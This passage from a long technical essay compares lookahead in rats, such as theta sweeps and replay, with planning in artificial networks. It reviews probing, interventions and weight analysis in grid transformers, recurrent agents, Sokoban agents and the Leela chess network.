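Jadhav's pulse interrupted replays whether they represented the left arm, the right arm, the path just taken or places unrelated to the choice. It also interrupted the ripple's effects on other brain regions, which might matter whatever path the hippocampus represented. If a rat then made a mistake, the experimenter couldn't tell which interrupted replay was responsible, or whether the mistake depended on losing the replay of a particular path.

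To test the replay of one path, such as the left arm, a researcher would need to decode each ripple as it begins and interrupt only those that represent that arm. As a control, she would interrupt the same number of ripples that represent other places. If blocking left-arm replays during the wait made the rat choose differently than it did under the control, the content of those replays would have guided its choice. If the rat chose the same arm but remembered the left arm less well the next day, preservation would be the better explanation.

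In the closest experiment, Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) disrupted replay by particular groups of cells and found a selective memory deficit, which shows that the content of replay can matter. Gillespie and colleagues cite it as evidence that replay during sleep helps store memories, which is a different question from whether awake replay guides a choice seconds later.

Blocking the replay of a single path just before a choice is difficult because the computer needs enough spikes to identify the path, and by then the hippocampus has already represented part of it. Waiting longer makes the identification more reliable but allows more of the replay to occur before it is interrupted. The two arms of a maze can also share a stem, so when a replay starts on the stem, the computer may not be able to tell which arm it represents until it is nearly over.

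## What would a sweep look like inside an artificial network?

To find a theta sweep, a neuroscientist needs cells that map places, a way to order their firing in time, and recordings from just before the rat turns. A similar search in an artificial network needs a counterpart for each, and each has its own problems.

| In the rat | In a network | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells | Hidden states that vary with position | The network may have no map, or one the probe can't read |
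| A decoder fitted while the rat runs | A probe fitted while the agent moves | The probe may work out the route by itself |
| Time within a theta cycle | Ticks, layers or tokens | One step may not be comparable with the next |
| The pause before the turn | Hidden states before the output | The network may already have settled on its choice |

### Is there a map to read?

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) looked for a map in a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens.

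The team trained a 12-layer transformer on random walks through a 4 × 4 grid. Each walk was a line of text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", with two-letter names for the squares. The names changed from one grid to the next, so the model couldn't memorise where "cd" was and had to infer it from the walk. Its only task was to predict the next move and the square it led to.

By layer 8, a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the hidden state, accounted for about 93% of the variation in the squares' coordinates (R² ≈ 0.93).

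To test whether the model relied on this map, the team erased the hidden states of all the past direction words at the input to one layer and asked the model to complete a loop of 4 to 12 moves. The model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers, but always succeeded when they did it at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, it had evidently moved the information it needed from the direction words into its other hidden states.

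This model had only learned to wander, so it had no destination to plan for. Baumgartner and colleagues also trained two models to write out the shortest path between two squares, and neither had as clear a map. One represented squares in mirror-image positions almost identically. The more flexible of the two still found shortest paths more than 97% of the time on 4 × 4 grids. So a network can find good routes without a map that a linear probe can read, and a sweep test that starts by decoding positions would miss the method it uses.

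A sweep also has to represent places where the agent isn't yet. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that linear decoders could recover a foraging agent's position from its hidden state up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The paper interprets this as a sign of a capacity for planning, but the result is evidence only that the hidden state contains information about future positions. If an agent always moves one square to the right at each step, its position in ten steps is its current position plus ten, so a probe can calculate the future position from the current one. Any agent with regular habits is partly predictable in this way, even if it never computes a future step.

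### Ticks, layers and tokens

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, so it can keep computing while its input stays the same. Each update is called a tick. Ticks are the best match for time within a theta cycle because the same connections act on the same units every time. One probe can therefore read the hidden state at every tick.

*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a network that computes in a series of steps called ticks. In one experiment, it received an image of a maze and had to produce a list of up to 100 moves from start to finish, which it updated at every tick. Over about 75 ticks, its attention moved step by step along the route. When the researchers ran the network for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the route past the 100 moves it had learned to predict.

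This looks a lot like a sweep, but attention shows which part of the image the network is reading, so it is closer to a rat's gaze than to its place cells. The network had no labels for where each part of the image lay, so its hidden state must have helped steer attention to the next stretch of the route. It would still take a probe to find out what that state represents. Training also prioritized the early steps of the route, which could by itself teach the network to work outwards from the start.

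Ticks have another problem. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), which studies a version of this network that classifies photographs, points out that every run starts from the same learned state. If a probe happens to read states near that start as "close to the fork" and later states as "far down the arm", every run will look like a forward sweep.

Most transformers have no ticks, so a researcher might look for order across layers instead. But Sion cautions that layers mark successive transformations of a representation, and a change across them is not automatically a sequence in time. Each layer has its own weights and can put the same information into a different form. In the grid model, squares formed a clear map by layer 7, but layers 11 and 12 grouped them by which moves they allowed, with all the central squares in one cluster. A probe fitted at layer 7 might therefore return different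 positions at layer 12 for squares that hadn't moved.

Fitting a new probe at each layer avoids this problem, but it doesn't by itself show whether the network works out moves one after another. Suppose the probes can read the next move from layer 3 onward, the second move from layer 5 and the third from layer 7. The network might be working out the moves in sequence, or it might be working on all three at once, with the later moves taking longer to reach a form that a linear probe can read. To tell these apart, the researcher can change the network's representation of the second move at layer 5 and see whether the third move changes at layer 7. It should change only if the network uses the second move to work out the third.

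The remaining candidate for a time axis is the sequence of tokens a language model writes. Tokens are ordered in time, and the model can use the hidden states of earlier tokens when it computes later ones. But each written token is an action that commits the model to a word, so following a plan from token to token is more like watching the rat run down the arm than observing a sweep at the fork. Tokens become a better time axis if the model takes extra internal steps before it writes the next word.

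Whichever axis the researcher uses, she has to measure before the choice. Sion points out that recording before the output does not guarantee this, because the network's answer may already be fixed by then. The rats in Tang and colleagues' experiment may also have picked a destination before reaching the fork. In a network that can produce an action at any tick, the researcher can easily check when the choice was made by stopping the network early. If it would already turn right at tick 2, a path down the right arm at ticks 3 to 8 comes too late to explain that choice, though the path may help with later moves.

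### A sweep test for a recurrent agent

Suppose an agent stands at the fork of a T-maze and runs several ticks before it moves. A researcher trains a probe to decode the agent's position from its hidden states across the maze. She applies the probe to each tick at the fork and measures how far along an arm each decoded position lies. She then calculates the rank correlation between tick number and distance, and compares it with the correlation after shuffling the ticks.

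If the decoded positions at three successive ticks are 1, 2 and 4 steps into the right arm, they are in forward order. But as with three place cells, chance would produce this order one time in six. With five ticks, the probability falls to 1 in 120. An agent that runs only three ticks before each move can therefore provide only weak evidence at any single choice.

Pooling many choices makes it easier to distinguish a real effect from chance. Over 600 choices, we would expect about 100 forward orders by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 150 would be very unlikely. However, this assumes that the choices are independent. If every run starts from the same state and drifts the same way, the 600 choices may just repeat one accident. To check for this, the researcher can also score each run against the correct path from a different maze. A shared drift should fit that path about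 as well as the correct path from the run's own maze.

Shuffling the ticks is also too weak a control because, like permuting time windows in a rat, it destroys the smoothness of the real activity. Suppose the decoded position moves at random, with an equal chance of going forwards or backwards at each tick. Three ticks involve two moves, so they will be in forward order one time in four. Five ticks will be in forward order one time in 16, but under shuffling the chance is only one in 120.

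The test can also miss real sweeps. In the model by Ji and colleagues, the represented position slides back to the animal at the end of a theta cycle instead of jumping. If an agent's hidden state did the same, the distances over five ticks might be 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. These distances have zero correlation with tick number, even though the first three form an outward sweep. In the model, adaptation makes cells fire less on the way back, so the outward part stands out. An artificial agent's activity may not differ between the two directions.

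Lookahead may not run outwards. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for the box-pushing game Sokoban that extends its plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. *Replay and compositional computation* (Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the items in a replay need not be successive states of the world. For example, a replay might combine the facts that a laptop contains a processor and that the processor draws 30 watts, giving the conclusion that the laptop draws at least 30 watts. A test for order along a path would not detect such a replay.

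The probe's training data also matter. A probe trained on the agent's current position may output the fork's location at every tick, because the hidden state still represents where the agent is and may store imagined places in another form. Training the probe on positions the agent reaches later may instead teach it to predict the route from the maze's layout.

### Networks that replay without planning

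One way to judge a positive result is to run the test on networks whose workings are already known. In *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) trained noisy recurrent networks to track a simulated animal's position. Each network received only the animal's velocity and had to produce the place-cell activity expected at the animal's location. The task had no goals, rewards or choices. When the team then switched off the velocity input but left the noise on, the decoded position moved smoothly around the arena, through much the same places the animal had visited.

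The explanation lies in how the networks learn to cope with noise. Noise keeps pushing the hidden state away from the patterns that correspond to real positions, and during training the network learns to push it back. With no input, the hidden state r changes over a short time Δt by

Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + √2 σ η.

Here p(r) is how common each hidden state was during training, σ is the size of the noise and η is a random push. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which points towards more common states. If the hidden state strays into a pattern that matches no position, this term pulls it back. But if the animal visited all positions equally often, no position is more common than its neighbours, so nothing resists a move from one to the next. The random pushes therefore carry the decoded position around the map. (The √2 appears because the team doubled the variance of the noise, which the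 effect doesn't require.)

Training shapes where the replay goes. When the simulated animal mostly kept to a ring in the middle of the arena, the network's replay with its input off mostly stayed there too. Another network learned to track the head direction of an animal that turned anticlockwise, and its activity partly kept this bias but sometimes reversed. Removing the noise doesn't prevent replay, because activity in networks trained and run without it still returned to familiar places, though each run covered less ground.

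In a test at a fork, an animal that pauses has zero velocity, so a network that tracks position from velocity alone would be in much the same state as Krishna's networks with their input off.

In *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) trained similar networks on paths through a T-maze, around a triangle and along the routes of simulated rats. On the T-maze, noise-driven replays followed the training paths from start to end. These replays would probably pass the sweep test, even though the network had never made a choice.

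The team then added adaptation and momentum to the trained networks. Adaptation, the process that makes sweeps alternate in the model by Ji and colleagues, stopped replays from getting stuck at the end of a path, so some went on to visit another endpoint. On a T-maze, this could look like a comparison of the two arms. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, let replays reach their endpoints in up to 30% less time than the training paths took. This made them at most about 1.4 times as fast as the training paths, well below most estimates for real replay.

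A network's activity can therefore trace ordered paths, reach several endpoints and run faster than the original movement without any planning. Krishna and colleagues suggest one possible way to distinguish noise-driven replay from the output of a network trained to generate realistic sequences. Their theory predicts only that noise-driven replay will match how often the network visited each place, whereas a generative network must also reproduce the order of the steps. But the T-maze replays also kept much of that order, so order alone does not reliably distinguish the two.

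A better test is to change the maze without retraining the network. Noise-driven replay reflects the paths in training, so it should not change when the researcher moves the food. Even a sweep that follows the food is not decisive evidence of planning, because the model by Yu and colleagues turns its sweeps towards a goal with one extra input and no planning. Adding a wall is a stricter test, because a signal that merely points to the food would pass straight through the wall, while a planned route should go around it.

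### Networks built to look ahead

The test also needs networks that are known to look ahead. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent that can simulate a path before it moves. The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units that navigates a 4 × 4 maze. The walls and the location of a hidden reward change every 20 seconds. Each time the agent finds the reward, the program moves the agent to a random square, and it has to find its way back.

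The agent can either take a real step, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a path of up to eight steps, which takes 120 milliseconds. It draws its imagined moves from the same policy it uses to act, and uses a learned model of the maze to predict where each one leads. It then receives the list of imagined moves and a signal for whether they reached the reward.

The researchers gave the agent the ability to imagine paths but let it learn when to do so. After training, it imagined a path on about 30% of its updates. When they forced it to imagine a set number of paths before setting off, its routes became shorter with each extra imagined path, up to at least 15. The benefit was much smaller when they blocked the results from reaching the network, so it did not come mainly from the extra computing time.

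They then tested the effect of a single imagined path. From the same hidden state in the same maze, they sampled imagined paths until they had one that reached the reward and one that did not. The successful path made the agent more likely to take that path's first step, and the unsuccessful path made the agent less likely to take its first step. This is direct evidence for the guidance claim, because only the imagined path differed.

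The agent makes a good positive control if the researcher records the temporary hidden state it uses while imagining. This state goes through the steps one at a time and receives each predicted location as input, so a probe should easily find an ordered path. The agent then returns to its original hidden state and receives the whole list of steps at once. A researcher who recorded only the main sequence of hidden states would see a single change instead of the separate steps.

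Jensen and colleagues also gave the maze task to 94 people. Both the people and the agent spent more time thinking when they were far from the reward and before the first move of a new route. Across individual moves, the agent's probability of imagining a path correlated with people's thinking time at 0.186. Distance to the reward alone correlated more strongly, at 0.272, and controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.070. The agent's behavior therefore predicts little about people's thinking time beyond the fact that longer routes take longer to plan.

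The comparison with rats used a reanalysis of recordings by Widloski and Foster from a maze whose walls and Home location changed between sessions. The rats' replays crossed walls less often, and passed through Home more often, than expected by chance. The rat's next move matched the first step of a replay more often when the replay reached Home without crossing a wall. This difference did not appear when the rat was leaving for an unknown location and so couldn't tell which replays were successful. When a rat replayed several paths in a row before returning Home, the later replays were more likely to reach Home, as in the agent.

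The researchers built the agent to imagine forward paths from its own position while it stood still, so its resemblance to forward replay in these respects isn't a discovery. The relationship between success and the next move is more informative, because the agent had to learn how to use the results. In rats, though, this relationship is only a correlation, like the link between sweeps and correct choices on the Honeycomb maze. Later replays might also improve partly because rats stop replaying after a successful one, though the enforced wait between rewards makes this less likely.

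These rats had to find a route around walls that moved between sessions, unlike the rats in Gillespie and colleagues' eight-arm maze. This difference might explain why replay was related to the rats' next move in this experiment but not in the eight-arm maze. The result makes replay a more plausible planning mechanism when the route is new.

In *REMI* (2025), another positive control, a recurrent planner drives a network of simulated grid cells towards a chosen destination. A decoder applied at each step recovers locations along the planned path. In a version with fewer grid cells, the path decoded from those cells was less smooth than the path decoded from another group of cells in the same network. A rough path may therefore reflect which units the researcher recorded rather than how well the network plans.

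Transformers can also learn to look ahead before they write a word. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to feed its hidden state back in as if it were a new token, for a fixed number of steps. The training objective ties the first of these hidden states to the next token, the second to the token after that, and so on. The steps work much like ticks, because the model writes nothing until they are complete.

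Sudoku shows why this might help. In one example from the paper, the first blank could be a 1 or a 3, but a later blank can only be a 3, so the first must be a 1. A two-layer model with this training solved 93.5% of 4 × 4 puzzles, compared with 78% for the same model with ordinary training. Adding the same number of blank "pause" tokens to the ordinary model raised its score to 86%, and giving it 32 layers raised it to only 80%, so neither extra tokens nor extra depth fully explains the gain. On 9 × 9 puzzles, the lookahead model solved 35.5%, while the ordinary and pause-token models each solved 12.5%. In a test with about 200 mazes, the lookahead model solved 21.5% and the ordinary model 18.5%, a difference of only about six mazes.

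A researcher should be able to read the future tokens in order from these hidden states, because the training objective put them in that order. But later steps also inform earlier ones. The model's prediction for the first blank became more certain as it added later steps, and the model did worse when the team blocked earlier steps from using later ones. A test only for outward movement would miss the part of the computation that settles the current choice.

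Noci and colleagues also tried to add lookahead to existing language models, using small versions of Olmo 2 and Qwen 2.5. Results on maths and logic problems were mixed and roughly matched ordinary training, and the models seemed to struggle to learn lookahead. A positive control for a sweep test on a large language model may therefore need lookahead built in from the start of training.

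## What do Sokoban agents compute before they move?

The networks in the last section that looked ahead did so because researchers built in the ability or trained them for it directly. Agents that learn to look ahead without such help are more informative. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

The usual board has 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes, four targets and some walls. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

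Suppose a simple level has two boxes. One is next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and the other box and its target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target immediately earns 1 point but blocks the corridor. The agent then can't earn the 1 point for placing the second box or the 10 points for finishing the level. To avoid this mistake, it has to consider what it will need to do many moves later. Remembering earlier levels won't help much, because researchers test the agent on levels it has never seen.

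### An agent with time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent agent on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, giving it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

The agent's hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. To update a layer, the network combines the numbers at each square with those at the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers update in turn, and this cycle, called a tick, runs three times before each move, so information passes through nine updates. The hidden state then carries over to the next move.

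After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. In the same setup, an earlier agent built to simulate future moves solved 84%, and a recurrent agent whose hidden state was not laid out like the board solved 74%.

Guez and colleagues then held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. This gave it up to 30 extra ticks, and it solved about 5% more of the levels. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from further internal computation. The recurrent agent without a board layout did not improve.

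This is what we would expect from an agent that plans, but the test doesn't show what the agent computes in the extra time.

### Arrows on the floor

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square, and gave every square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

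They trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few for it to compute a route by itself. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the contents of the board.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. For each label, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct and R is the share of squares with that label that the probe labels correctly. On the agent's own movements, the board-only probe got an F1 of 0.90 for "never", 0.23 for "right" and zero for the other three labels, for a macro F1 of 0.23.

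| What the probe predicts | What it reads | From the agent's three layers | From the board alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent enters from | One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Where a box gets pushed | One square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Where the agent enters from | A 3 × 3 block | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Where a box gets pushed | A 3 × 3 block | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square comparison is too easy to beat, because a probe given a single square of the board has no information about the walls, boxes and targets around it. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and probes on the agent's hidden states still score much higher. But no linear probe can trace a route across a board, so the gap shows only that the agent has processed the board, which it could have done without planning. Using a larger block of hidden states raised the scores only slightly, which suggests that the information about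 each square is mostly stored at that square's position.

The probes' outputs, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues independently found a similar encoding in their own copy of the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

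Bush and colleagues also tested the more obvious idea that the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but did only a little better than probes trained on the board itself. So the plan is more like a set of directions tied to individual squares than a list of moves. Testing only for a list might have led a researcher to conclude that the agent hardly plans.

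### A plan that grows from both ends

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps and applied the one-square probes at each of the 15 ticks to see the plan form. The scores rose over the ticks. They had trained these probes on the last tick of each step, so low scores at a step's first two ticks could partly reflect a difference in format. That can't explain why plans also improve from one step to the next, which Taufeeque and colleagues found too. A stored prediction, such as a successor representation, would be available at once and wouldn't be expected to keep improving while the board stayed the same.

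Levels with the corridor trap give better evidence for step-by-step computation. Bush and colleagues built corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three extra steps respectively. Each additional four squares therefore required about one more step, or three ticks. In the examples they show, the decoded path grew backward from the far end, and the agent dropped its greedy first push once the path reached the entrance.

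The agent also gains time to compute by walking in loops. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes returns to where it started without touching a box, mostly within the first five moves of a level. This looks like the rat's pause at a fork, but its purpose is easier to test. Forcing the agent to idle for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the team replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. The loops also came when the plan was poor, with the probe's F1 score at 0.51 at the start of a loop, compared with 0.68 at the same point in other episodes.

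The agent extends some of its plan's arrows forwards from a box towards a target and others backwards from a target towards a box, until the two ends join in the middle. It does this for several boxes at once, often within a single tick. Bush and colleagues call this parallelized bidirectional search. Most planning programs extend one path at a time, but this network updates every square together, so extra paths take no extra time.

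Bush and colleagues also tried the added-wall test from the last section. They put a wall across the planned route after the agent's first step, and the plan moved to another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the counts don't measure how often the agent replans.

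The sweep test can miss a plan that grows from both ends. Suppose seven squares in a row lie between a box and its target, and the plan gains one square at each end per tick. Squares 1 and 7 join at the first tick, 2 and 6 at the second, 3 and 5 at the third, and 4 at the last. The correlation between a square's distance from the box and the tick at which it joins is then zero. A decoder that outputs the average position would give square 4 at every tick, as if nothing had moved. One that outputs the most likely position might jump from end to end, which would look like disorder.

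With four boxes, there may be several such paths at once, and none has to start at the agent. A detector that expects a single path running outwards from the agent could therefore find nothing in the clearest known case of learned planning. The decoders used on rats are also poorly suited to several paths at once, because their probabilities must add up to one over the whole track.

Bush's probes avoided this because they make a separate prediction for each square. A sweep test could do the same, then check whether squares closer to either end of a route join the plan earlier. In the seven-square example, that correlation is perfect. The test requires the researcher to know where paths might start, which is easy in Sokoban and much harder in most other tasks.

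### Repainting the arrows

To find out whether the plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues changed it. A linear probe has a vector w for each label, and adding that vector to the hidden state g at a square,

g′ = g + w,

makes the square look more like one with that label. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. The team added the "never" vector along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way.

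| Success rate by layer changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random vectors of similar size worked surprisingly often, though their success rate varied greatly from one set to the next. Perhaps any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The clearest comparison is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's vectors worked 81% of the time and random ones 4%. In the examples the team shows, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the intervention did more than trigger a single move.

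Bush's levels were simple. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change one move at a time in difficult levels, and their success rates were lower. Editing the box plan produced the intended move in 49% of cases, and in 83% when they counted a success if any alternative direction worked without obviously trapping the box. Edits that would trap a box tended to fail. Edits to the agent's own planned path worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. These low rates for path edits probably don't contradict the high rates in Bush's levels, where the agent had to walk some distance without pushing anything. When the agent is pushing a box, the box plan largely determines where it walks.

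### From probes to weights

Probes and edits show that the network has a plan and that the plan affects its moves, but they don't show how the network builds it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this by examining the network's weights.

The three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. The team found that a single channel can represent movement in one direction. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that a box there will get pushed right. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which carry the plans for boxes and for the agent. The other 37 mostly hold the next action, the positions of objects, or values the team could not interpret.

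To check this division, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the group recompute from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 11%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

Small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, extend the plan by passing activity between neighbouring squares. In the "box right" channel, one set of weights copies activity one square to the right, continuing a path forwards from a box. Another copies it one square to the left, continuing a path backwards from a target. Other weights copy activity from one direction's channel into another's, which produces a turn. These weights are weaker, so a path usually turns only when it can't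 go straight on.

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The same weights spread those values back along the path, erasing its last few squares until another branch can take over. In one level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, retreated and found the right route. When the team forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path continued through the wall instead of retreating.

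Across 512 levels, a similar change stopped the erasure in 85% of the cases tested in long-term channels, which hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. In short-term channels, it did so in only 49% of cases, partly because negative values there have other uses. The network needs both kinds of channel because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

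Knowing the weights also let the team predict and fix a failure. The network had trained only on small boards, and on very large ones its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. As a rough illustration, if 90% of the activity survives each copy from one square to the next, 35% is left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise 90% to 108%, so the signal would no longer fade. When the researchers multiplied the network's actual weights by 1.2, it solved a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed. Larger factors could make the plan chaotic.

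The gain over probes in controlling the agent was mixed. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own path, the rate rose from 21% to 53%. Edits to the channels that hold only the next action worked 99% of the time, but this is little evidence of planning, since any agent must represent its next action somewhere. The larger advance is in the evidence about computation, because the weights show what makes the arrows in Bush's pictures grow. With the probes' output alone, the growth could have been a pattern that an observer read into it.

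The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its plan. But the team found the same kinds of channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from different random starts, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

### Does the agent compare its options?

An agent could plan without comparing plans, by building one and revising it whenever it hits an obstacle. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent did not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They had not found a representation of each plan's value, and extra thinking time did not correlate with the amount of work a standard search program needed on the same levels.

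The later analysis of the weights partly revises this account, because it found that the network briefly represented a route it did not choose. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at the first tick. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the slightly more active route shut down the other within about two steps. When the researchers deleted those connections, both routes stayed active.

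However, the agent compares routes crudely, usually taking the shorter one but not seeming to measure length. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of its target. The network chose the longer plan, whose activity was stronger on arrival because of the path its last stretch took. When the longer plan started three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. Short routes normally win because they connect first, so the process is more like a race than a calculation of which route is worth more.

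The 2025 paper nevertheless argues that the path activity works somewhat like a value, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. It calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained network that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how much evaluation one requires, but the evidence for lookahead doesn't depend on the label. The agent computes future moves step by step before it acts, and altering those computed moves changes its behavior.

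### Beyond a network shaped like its board

Sokoban suits this design unusually well because its rules are local, the hidden state has a position for every square, and the boxes and targets are obvious points to plan from.

The plans also appear in agents with slightly different designs. Bush and colleagues found them in an agent with one layer and nine ticks, and in one with nine layers and a single tick. They also tested a ResNet, which has 24 blocks and no recurrence, so each block runs only once. Probes for box moves improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's moves until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network works out the box routes first and the agent's path later, using layers in place of ticks. But in two of the four examples shown, it had no complete plan by the tenth block. All these networks also preserve the board's spatial layout.

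Changing the game had more effect. In a small version of Pac-Man, probes for the same labels revealed little. They did better when predicting only which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Bush and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network also stored directions, and they report no edits to these plans. The agent seemed to plan as far as the next useful object instead of to the end of the game, so probes with a fixed horizon may only approximate what it represents.

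An agent whose network isn't laid out like its world is a harder test. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (June 2025) applies methods from animal research to such an agent. The agent moves around a 96 × 96 grid but sees only a window of 9 × 11 squares. It must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and food runs out where it has recently eaten. Its hidden state is a single list of 512 numbers with no built-in place for any square.

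In a new arena, the agent first explored in widening loops. It then took direct routes back to food patches it had found, much as foraging animals do. In a regression on its choice of patch, measured 50 steps before it ate, the agent favoured patches where it had eaten less and avoided those where it had met more predators. Nearby water did not affect its choice. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made the agent perform much worse.

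These results show memory and sensible choices, but an agent could produce them without lookahead, by remembering where a patch is and heading towards it. The study's decoding of future positions doesn't establish lookahead either, because the agent's habits make its movements predictable. The researchers fitted and tested each decoder on different parts of the same episode, in which the agent kept returning to the same patches.

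In some versions, the researchers trained the agent to report its own position, so a readable map in those networks is partly a result of that training. The decoder also reads only one hidden state at a time, so it can't show whether the network worked out a route in steps. The study is therefore evidence that the hidden states contain a map, but it is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban work that a network computes a route.

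The difference may lie in the agents themselves or only in what researchers can read from them. In Sokoban, researchers knew where to look for each square's part of the plan. With a list of 512 numbers, they would first have to find out how the network represents a place it might visit, and then whether it represents several such places at once. Guez's agent without a board layout did not benefit from extra time, which hints that the layout helps a network learn to plan. But that agent was also a weaker player, so the comparison can't show that the layout is necessary.

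## Does a chess network look ahead in a single pass?

The Sokoban agents improve a plan over many ticks, but some chess networks play well after a single pass through their layers. The best-studied is the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a search program that tries out moves and follows their consequences, but researchers can switch the search off and play the move the network ranks first. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot playing this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites another searchless agent that was rated 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament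 of engines.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model, so every square has its own hidden state at every layer. The network scores a move using only the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

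The network learned to play by imitating the results of searches, so it benefits from anticipating what a search would find, but it may do this without looking ahead.

### Puzzles that need foresight

In one of the team's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h column. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight looks wasted unless one notices the rook move. These papers count each player's turn as a move, so the knight move is the first, the pawn capture the second and the rook move the third.

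Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. To remove easy puzzles, they discarded any in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than a 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They kept the rest only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

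For each puzzle, a program then looked for a corrupted copy of the board, made by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. To isolate what Leela computes that the weak network doesn't, the change had to push Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while barely affecting the weak network. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, a square the rook's check has to cross.

### One puzzle, three tests

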